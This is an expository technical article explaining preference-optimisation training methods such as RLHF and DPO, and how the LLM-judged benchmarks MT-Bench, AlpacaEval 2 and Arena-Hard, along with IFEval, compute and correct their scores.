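# Scoring alignment training methods with chat and instruction benchmarks

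## Training methods and the benchmarks that score them

Alignment training methods turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Researchers have proposed many of these methods since 2022. A paper that introduces a new method usually supports it with scores from a few public tests of chat and instruction following: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and IFEval. Another language model grades the answers in the first three, and a short program grades them in IFEval. The paper typically claims that the new method scores, say, 48.3 where the standard method scores 46.4. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of what the methods do to a model and what the tests measure.

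### Learning from examples and from preferences

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Much of the improvement in a model's answers comes from this step. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small LLaMA model on 10,000 examples and asked people to compare its answers, before and after fine-tuning, with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The LLaMA model won 6.5% of the comparisons before fine-tuning and 44.3% after.

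Imitation requires someone to write good answers, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two. A preference pair records that choice as a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. The rater can be a person or a model. UltraFeedback, the public dataset behind most of the comparisons discussed here, contains answers from many models, rated by GPT-4, and yields about 60,000 pairs. Preference optimisation is the general name for training on such pairs.

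The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number $r$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If answer 1's reward is one point higher, for example, that probability is 73%, compared with 50% when the rewards are equal. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score. Reward models are accurate only on answers similar to those they were trained on, so the objective subtracts a penalty equal to a coefficient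 $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model.

### DPO and its relatives

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The model that maximises "reward minus KL penalty" has a known form: take the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Read backwards, this means that a trained model's probabilities already imply a reward, namely $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its own probability for an answer and the SFT model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

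$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is the loss for one pair; training minimises its average over the dataset. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, normally the SFT model, so $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer. The two models start out identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowers the loser's by 3, a difference of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is now 0.474. With $\beta = 0.01$ it is still 0.668, and the model has to move much further from the reference to reach the same loss. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

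The choice of $\beta$ greatly affects DPO's benchmark score. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 19.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 6.6 with $\beta = 0.80$. The SFT model scored 6.8 before preference training.

Later methods mostly change one part of this recipe. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model. Its reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, and the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by a set margin. This was meant to match the reward to how a model generates text, which uses only the model's own probabilities. After DPO, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. *KTO* (2024) learns from single answers labelled "good" or "bad" instead of pairs, with a loss modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people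 weigh gains and losses. *ORPO* (2024) combines the preference step with SFT. The model learns to imitate the winning answer while an extra term raises the winner's odds relative to the loser's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or an instruction about format. The model earns a reward only if its answer passes the check, so the reward does not depend on a learned estimate of human preferences. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used RLVR as the last stage of training, after SFT and DPO.

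### Why the training numbers cannot rank the methods

Training losses can't be compared across DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO, because each method minimises a different function. Even within DPO, the loss depends on $\beta$. In the worked example, the same model has a loss of 0.474 or 0.668 on the same pair, depending on the value of $\beta$. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) present a variant of DPO that adapts the weight on the winning answer, and they warn that neither its loss nor its reward margin is directly comparable with DPO's.

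Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. It does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but it is computed on answers already in the dataset rather than on those the trained model writes, which are the only ones a user will see.

A single reward model could instead score the answers of every method, as *ORPO* did for some of its comparisons. But a reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training can exploit its mistakes. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues found that as they optimised harder against the reward model, the win rate among human raters rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This is called over-optimisation, and a ranking by reward would put the most over-optimised model first.

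Ideally, people would compare the models' answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers, kept the 16 who agreed best with the researchers' own judgments, and paid $242 for each model they evaluated on 805 instructions. That is affordable for a single evaluation but much less so during development. Chen and colleagues ran 32 training runs to compare AdaDPO with DPO, and evaluating them all at the same rate would have cost over $7,700, not counting any reruns with changed settings. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". They also launched Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It collects votes on a large scale, but Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality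 Benchmarks*, consider it too slow and expensive for developers who need frequent evaluations.

### The four benchmarks

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated raters matched the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for an additional human rater. The judge did about as well as another person in both studies, but the large gap between their agreement rates suggests that raw agreement depends heavily on the answers being judged and how agreement is counted.

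In pairwise benchmarks, a judge compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with a baseline answer. One fixed model wrote the baseline answers in advance, and every tested model is compared with the same ones. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, with ties or probabilities counted fractionally. For example, if the judge gives the tested model's answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 of being better on four prompts, the win rate is 1.8 / 4 = 45%. A model compared with its own answers gets 50%.

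| Benchmark | Year | Prompts | What is compared | Grader | Reported number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 2023 | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | Nothing; each answer gets its own grade | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Mean rating from 1 to 10 |
| IFEval | 2023 | 541 | The answer with the constraints in its prompt | A program | Percentage of prompts or constraints satisfied |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 2023; length control added in 2024 | 805 | The answer with GPT-4 Turbo's answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
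| Arena-Hard | 2024 | 500 | The answer with GPT-4-0314's answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built at Google. Unlike the other benchmarks, IFEval uses only verifiable constraints, which are instructions a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". Its scores don't depend on anyone's taste, but they also don't measure how good the writing is.

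The benchmarks' prompts differ as much as their graders. MT-Bench uses handwritten questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. AlpacaEval's instructions come from five earlier test sets and resemble everyday requests to a chatbot. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues used a language model to filter 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for difficulty and specificity, which left mostly technical problems. A training method that improves everyday explanations but not programming could therefore raise a model's AlpacaEval score without raising its Arena-Hard score.

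### How they became the common yardstick

AlpacaEval grew out of *AlpacaFarm* (May 2023), a cheap simulation of human feedback for people who develop training methods. The main test of the simulation was whether simulated and human raters ranked methods in the same order. The rankings nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over all systems and 0.94 over those the team had trained itself (1 would mean an identical order). The simulation could still get individual comparisons wrong. Human raters placed the PPO model slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55.1% and 52.9% against Davinci003, while the simulated raters placed it far below, at 46.8% and 61.4%. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), AlpacaEval began as a development metric, and its later use as a public leaderboard exposed biases that developers could exploit.

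MT-Bench, released in June 2023, addressed a different problem. Users strongly preferred chat-tuned models to their base models, but established exams such as the multiple-choice test MMLU could not effectively distinguish the two. By March 2024, *ORPO* was presenting AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores as its main evidence. However, MT-Bench often failed to separate strong models. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models, counting a pair as separated if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, while Arena-Hard separated 87.4% at a cost of about $20 per tested model.

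The SimPO paper then turned a habit into something like a standard. Meng and colleagues scored nine preference-optimisation methods on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench from four starting models, released the trained models, and encouraged others to adopt the same settings. Others did, and they still do:

- In February 2026 Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reported all three benchmarks for a method called MixDPO, with the newer and cheaper GPT-4.1 as judge.
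- In May 2026 Chen and colleagues reported all three for AdaDPO.
- In October 2026 Qu and colleagues reported AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and left out Arena-Hard because OpenAI had retired the judge model that earlier results depended on.

IFEval spread slightly differently, through work on whole training pipelines and on training data. Lambert and colleagues included it in the test suite that guided the development of Tülu 3. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (April 2026) used it to test models trained on selected subsets of a dataset, and training on the full dataset produced higher scores.

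### Two questions about a score

Whether AdaDPO outperforms DPO depends on the benchmark. The best AdaDPO run beat the best DPO run on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 48.3 against 46.4. It scored lower on Arena-Hard, 41.5 to 42.9, and slightly higher on MT-Bench, 8.03 to 8.01.

The difference might disappear with other prompts, another training run or another judge. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusions from the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench gaps. For AlpacaEval 2, their better argument is that AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled score in 13 of 16 combinations of settings, which is harder to attribute to one lucky run. Even the order of established methods varies between papers. For Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues measured DPO ahead of SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 (9.4 to 6.8), while Qu and colleagues measured SimPO narrowly ahead of DPO (19.7 to 19.2).

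A model can improve on a chat benchmark while getting worse at another task. In the largest Tülu 3 model, the DPO stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.4 to 49.8, far too much to be noise. The same stage lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9, although the average over the whole test suite rose by two points. RLVR then raised MATH to 67.3 but changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.6 points. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval would conclude that DPO produced nearly all the improvement and RLVR almost none.

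Gains on these benchmarks may sometimes come partly from style. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues drew 16 answers from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, which increased the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters. Both simulated and human raters preferred longer answers.

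## Running MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

In all three benchmarks that use an LLM judge, the tested model answers a fixed list of prompts, the judge reads the answers, and a script turns the judge's verdicts into one number. The scripts count the verdicts differently. If the judge slightly prefers a model's answer to the baseline answer on every prompt, the model gets 100% on Arena-Hard but might get only 60% on AlpacaEval 2, where the script averages the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the model's answer.

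### MT-Bench: the average of 160 ratings

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. In one mathematics question, the model is given $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and must find $f(2)$, which is 0. In the follow-up, it must find an $x$ at which $f(x) = 0$, so a model that solved the first part already has the answer. In one writing question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

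A run has four steps:

1. The tested model answers the first question and then the follow-up, with its first answer still in the conversation.
2. GPT-4 reads the first answer, writes a short explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. Its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider.
3. GPT-4 reads the whole conversation and rates the second answer.
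4. The script averages all 160 ratings.

The MT-Bench script adds up GPT-4's ratings of a model's first and follow-up answers, then divides the total by 160. AdaDPO scored 8.03 and DPO scored 8.01, a difference of about three points in that total. GPT-4 could produce that difference by rating a single answer 8 instead of 5.

For mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, the judge also gets a reference answer, because GPT-4 judged poorly without one. Zheng and colleagues showed it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6. In many of those, it repeated a mistake from the answer it was judging, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call, without seeing the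 answers being judged, and added its solution to the judging prompt, which reduced the failures to 3.

MT-Bench can also run as a pairwise comparison. *llm judge*, the guide to the benchmark's code from LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, recommends rating single answers by default, and papers normally report that version. Rating single answers takes fewer judgments when there are many models, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single ratings may miss small differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

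### AlpacaEval 2: an average of probabilities

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are mostly short. They average 165 characters and range from 12 to 1,917, according to *alpaca eval* in the documentation for EvalScope, a third-party testing package. The tested model answers each instruction once. The judge then receives the instruction with the new answer and the baseline answer, which appear in random order under neutral labels. It outputs a single token, the label of the better answer.

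The script uses the probability of each label as well as the judge's choice. Suppose the log-probability is −0.2 for the tested model's label and −1.8 for the baseline's. The probabilities are then 0.82 and 0.17, with the remainder on other tokens, and the tested model gets 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.17) = 0.83 for this instruction. Two identical answers get 0.5 each. The raw win rate is the average over all 805 instructions. The software also estimates a length-controlled win rate from the same verdicts, which has been its default since March 2024. EvalScope's version reports only the raw win rate, so its results are not comparable with the length-controlled scores in most papers.

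AlpacaEval stores each verdict in a file as a number between 1 and 2. The official documentation, on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, defines the win rate as the average of these numbers minus 1, so a stored value of 1.83 means 0.83 for the tested model. One sentence on the page assigns the 0.83 to the baseline instead, but that contradicts the formula. The software also saves every verdict and reuses it when the same instruction and answers come up again, so getting the same score from a second run is not evidence that the judge is consistent.

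AlpacaEval scores from before January 2024 usually come from its first version, which used Davinci003 as the baseline and recorded each verdict as a plain win or loss. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% in that version. Its raw win rate was 23.6% in version 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

### Choosing Arena-Hard's 500 prompts

Li and colleagues started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. They turned the remaining prompts into vectors that represent their meaning, then used a clustering algorithm to group them into about 4,000 topics.

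GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. For example, "Yo, what up my brother" got no points, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video got all seven. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. (The designers' announcement on Arena's website gives the topic threshold as six.) They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

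These filters favour prompts an expert would find demanding, and they remove a lot of what people ask chatbots. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and only 17.9% got six points or more.

### From Arena-Hard verdicts to a score

In the original version, v0.1, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares both models' answers with its own, points out mistakes, and picks one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. The judge repeats the comparison for each prompt with the order of the two models' answers swapped, so a full run produces 1,000 verdicts.

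The scoring script counts a slight preference as one win and a strong preference as three. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Li and colleagues wanted large losses to cost more than small ones, because this spreads the models further apart. Here is one prompt on which the judge's verdict depends on the order:

| Order of the answers | Verdict | Wins | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested model first | Tested model significantly better | 3 | 0 |
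| Baseline first | Baseline slightly better | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | 1 |

The tested model has three wins out of four, a weighted score of 75%. If every verdict counted once, it would score 50%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page uses an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, where a strong win is worth 1 and a slight loss 0.25, so this prompt would score 62.5%. The choice of rule also makes a large difference to a model's overall score. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o averages 66.8% on the even scale, compared with 79.2% in the ranking by Li and colleagues. Slight wins probably explain much of the gap, since Arena-Hard counts them as full wins and the even scale counts them as 0.75.

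Weighting also gives some prompts more influence than others. Suppose the tested model loses slightly in both orders on a second prompt. The average of the two prompts' scores is (75% + 0%) / 2 = 37.5%, but Arena-Hard pools the wins and losses first, which gives 3 wins out of 6, or 50%. A prompt adds six wins or losses to the pool if both verdicts are strong, but only two if both are slight. A model can therefore gain a lot from a few prompts on which the baseline answer has a serious mistake.

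### The Bradley–Terry fit

The script converts the wins and losses into a score with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. Each model has a strength $s$, and the probability that the tested model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ is

$$p = \sigma(s_m - s_b).$$

Fitting means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With $W$ weighted wins and $L$ weighted losses, the log-probability of the results is

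$$\ell = W\log p + L\log(1-p).$$

At the maximum its derivative with respect to $p$ is zero:

$$\frac{W}{p} - \frac{L}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

For two models, then, the fitted win probability equals the share of weighted wins. In the example, $W = 3$ and $L = 1$ give $p = 0.75$. The difference in strength is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, which the logistic function converts back to 75%.

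Adding more models doesn't change this, because Arena-Hard compares each of them only with the baseline. If the baseline's strength is set at zero, each model's strength appears only in the terms for its own comparisons, so the fit can find each strength separately. Bradley–Terry and the plain win rate against the baseline produce the same score as long as every comparison involves the baseline and both methods use the same weights, although Arena describes the Bradley–Terry scores as statistically more stable. The fit would matter if tested models were also compared with each other, as they are in Chatbot Arena, where a win over a strong opponent should count for more. It also allows added terms for length and formatting, which is how style control works.

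The script computes a confidence interval with the bootstrap. It draws a new set of comparisons from the original ones, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then recomputes the score. It repeats this 100 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 20.6%, with an interval from 18.6 to 22.5, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 21.3%, with an interval from 19.4 to 23.5. The intervals overlap, so Li and colleagues would not count the two models as separated. Because the bootstrap only resamples existing verdicts, the interval leaves out the variation that comes from generating the answers again or retraining the model.

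### Arena-Hard v2.0

The developers released a second version of Arena-Hard in 2025. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the code repository, it has new prompts and adds a set for creative writing.

| | v0.1 | v2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 500 hard | 500 new hard, 250 creative |
| Baseline answers | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for the hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones |
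| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

A score of 50% on Arena-Hard v0.1 means that the judge rates a model level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On the hard prompts of v2.0, the same score means that the judge rates it level with o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Most open models will score much lower on v2.0, and no formula converts one score into the other, because the prompts, the baseline and the judge all changed. The hard and creative scores in v2.0 also use different baselines, so their average has no clear meaning. If a paper reports an "Arena-Hard" score without the version and the judge, readers can't tell which model its own was compared with.

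### Settings that change the score

The benchmarks leave several decisions to the user, starting with how the tested model generates its answers.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token. MT-Bench's script uses 0.7 for writing and roleplay, where variety does little harm, and 0 for mathematics and coding, where one badly chosen token can make the answer wrong. AlpacaEval lets whoever runs the model choose the temperature. Above 0, a model's answers change from run to run, and AlpacaEval's maintainers warn on the PyPI page that a score may differ slightly when they rerun a submission.

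A limit on answer length can cut an answer off, and the judge will usually prefer a complete one. *AlpacaFarm* allowed only 300 tokens. AlpacaEval allows 2,000, and its developers generated new baseline answers to match, so its scores are not comparable with *AlpacaFarm*'s even where the instructions are the same. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes 861 tokens on average, about twice the baseline's 423. A limit of 1,024 tokens would probably cut off many of its answers in mid-sentence.

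The chat template is the arrangement of markers that shows a model where each turn of a conversation starts and ends. If the test uses a different template from the one the model was trained with, the model may answer badly, or fail to stop and go on to write the user's next question. MT-Bench's code picks a template based on the model's name, so it may pick the wrong one for a newly trained model named after an experiment. LMSYS tells users to make sure that the right template loads.

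Many templates also have room for a system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the user's first message. Dubois and colleagues showed that one instruction about style can greatly change a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own answers on AlpacaEval 2, but its raw win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

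Sometimes a model's score changes between runs and the cause is hard to find. Li and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 55.7% on Arena-Hard in their main ranking, but 44.5% without any special prompt in an experiment on system prompts. They don't explain the 11-point difference, which is more than many new training methods gain over DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same in both places, 23.3% and 23.1%, so the judge probably didn't cause the difference. It seems more likely that something changed in how they ran the Llama model, such as its template or default system prompt.

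Reports also need to name the exact judge model, because "GPT-4 Turbo" covers several. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 both use gpt-4-1106-preview. The PyPI page recommends one judge setting for AlpacaEval 2, but some of its example commands select another, so a user who copies them may not be running the standard test. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on AlpacaEval, and Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself as the judge. All three judges ranked the five tested models in the same order. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared in one table, even if the judges would rank the models the same way.

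Finally, judges tend to favour the answer they read first. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first MT-Bench question twice, so that neither answer had a systematic advantage, and showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs. It chose whichever answer came first on 30% and whichever came second on 5%. If the consistent verdicts split evenly, a model exactly as good as the baseline would win 32.5% + 30% = 62.5% of comparisons when its answers always come first, and 37.5% when they always come second. The bias is close to its worst here because the answers were so similar, but two versions of the same model often give similar answers too.

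Arena-Hard deals with position bias by judging each pair of answers in both orders. AlpacaEval uses one random order per instruction, which needs half as many judgments, and the bias evens out over 805 instructions. It derives the order from the instruction's text, so every tested model gets the same order on a given instruction and any remaining bias affects them all alike. A custom comparison script needs one of these safeguards. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule in their experiments, where an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it in both orders and anything else was a tie.

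### The designers' evidence of agreement with people

The designers of all three benchmarks checked their judges against human votes in 2023 and 2024, with the models of the time.

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes for MT-Bench from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Their finding of over 80% agreement excludes ties. On that measure, GPT-4 matched a human voter 85% of the time, and two humans matched each other 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

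Agreement rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for the most similar pairs to close to 100% for the most unequal. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which scored 2.61 on MT-Bench, to GPT-4, which scored 8.99. For two versions of one model, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, agreement would be about 70%, so the 85% figure is too high for comparing training methods.

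On about 650 pairs of answers, the GPT-4 judge of AlpacaEval 1 matched the majority of crowdworkers 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single crowdworker. According to the PyPI page, always choosing the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time, only 7 points less than the GPT-4 judge. The benchmark did better at ranking whole models. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between raw AlpacaEval 2 scores and Chatbot Arena, over 38 models.

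When LMSYS (2024) announced Arena-Hard on 19 April 2024, it argued that rank correlation is not enough because it doesn't account for how certain the ranking is. LMSYS proposed reporting two measures, separability and agreement. Separability is the share of model pairs that a benchmark can distinguish. Agreement is the average score over the pairs that Chatbot Arena's human votes separate. A benchmark scores 1 for each of these pairs that it confidently ranks in the same order as the votes, −1 for each that it confidently ranks in the opposite order, and 0 for each that it can't separate.

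The later paper by Li and colleagues defines agreement as an average over all pairs, including those that the human votes fail to separate. That can't be how they calculated it. The votes separated 85.8% of the pairs, which would then be the highest possible score, and Arena-Hard's score is higher. These are their results for 20 models:

| | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
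| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |

The benchmarks are nearly equal in rank correlation. MT-Bench put the models in almost the right order, but its confidence intervals were so wide that it could reliably separate only 43 of the 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 166 and AlpacaEval 2 separated 158, so Arena-Hard is a large improvement over MT-Bench but only a small one over AlpacaEval 2.

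Li and colleagues also tested whether filtering the prompts had helped, by comparing Arena-Hard with two sets of 500 random Chatbot Arena prompts. To save money, they judged each prompt only once, with the baseline answer first, which probably explains why Arena-Hard did worse here than in the full test. It confidently separated 80.5% of model pairs, compared with 74.7% and 76.3% for the random sets. Agreement with human votes differed much more, at 84.2% for Arena-Hard compared with 57.5% and 66.1% for the random sets.

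These results depend on both the prompts and the judge. On the same prompts, agreement fell from 90.9% to 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, to 65.6% with Llama 3 70B, and to 84.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Arena found that Claude 3 Opus was reluctant to call an answer significantly better and often treated serious errors in code or mathematics as minor. When strong verdicts count three times, a lenient judge brings the models' scores closer together.

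The 20 models also differed widely in quality. Vicuna-33B had a win rate of 8.6%, while Claude 3 Opus had 60.4%. Papers on training methods usually compare models whose win rates differ by a few points, and Arena-Hard will separate far fewer than 87% of such pairs.

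## Correcting scores for length and formatting

Preference training tends to make a model's answers longer, and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. A training method can therefore raise a raw win rate without improving the content of the answers. Some of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 may come from length, like the points GPT-4 Turbo gained just from being asked for more detail. Benchmark designers have tried to correct for this by estimating the effect of length and subtracting it, or by comparing answers of similar length.

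### How much longer the answers get

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two sets of human preferences. The winning answers were about 5% longer than the losing ones in the dialogue data and about 8% longer in the summaries, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, so two DPO runs that differ only in $\beta$ can get different raw win rates partly because of length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a smaller increase of 10% to 40% for chat models with 8 and 13 billion parameters.

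Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected AlpacaEval verdicts on 258 models and found that the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239, a gap of 36%. The gap was 20% in human votes from Chatbot Arena and 13% in UltraFeedback. Better models may write more, so these gaps don't show that length caused the preference. Stronger evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, cited in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), who found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF gets from existing reward models.

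### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length with a logistic regression. For each instruction $x$, it predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the answer of the tested model $m$ to that of the baseline $b$:

$$q=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

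The model term is the same for every instruction and measures the model's quality relative to the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference over the whole test. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that the tenth extra paragraph matters less than the first. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is high for instructions on which the baseline is easy to beat, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how much that affects this model.

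The developers estimated the $\gamma_x$ values once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. For a new model, the software keeps those values and fits only the other coefficients, using that model's 805 verdicts. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predicted probabilities:

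$$\text{LC win rate}=100\cdot\text{average over }x\text{ of }\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Here is an example without the instruction term. Suppose the model effect is −0.8, the length coefficient is 0.6, and every answer is 1.5 standard deviations longer than the baseline answer. Since $\tanh(1.5)=0.905$, the length term is $0.6\times0.905=0.543$.

- Before correction: $\sigma(-0.8+0.543)=\sigma(-0.257)=43.6\%$
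- After correction: $\sigma(-0.8)=31.0\%$

Length added 12.6 points to this model's score. If its answers were 3 standard deviations longer instead, the uncorrected score would rise only slightly, to 44.9%, because tanh has almost reached its maximum.

The formula keeps two useful properties of a win rate. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 31% into 69%.

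In real data, the length difference between the model's and the baseline's answers varies across instructions, which makes it possible to estimate $\phi$. The estimate depends on whether the judge favours the model more on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's. If the model's answers were always longer by the same amount, the regression could not separate the effect of the length term from that of the model term.

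### Tests of the length correction

Dubois and colleagues made their requests for brevity and detail to other models besides GPT-4 Turbo, and compared the raw win rates with the length-controlled ones. These are the results for three models:

| Model | Win rate | Asked to be concise | No request | Asked for detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
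| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

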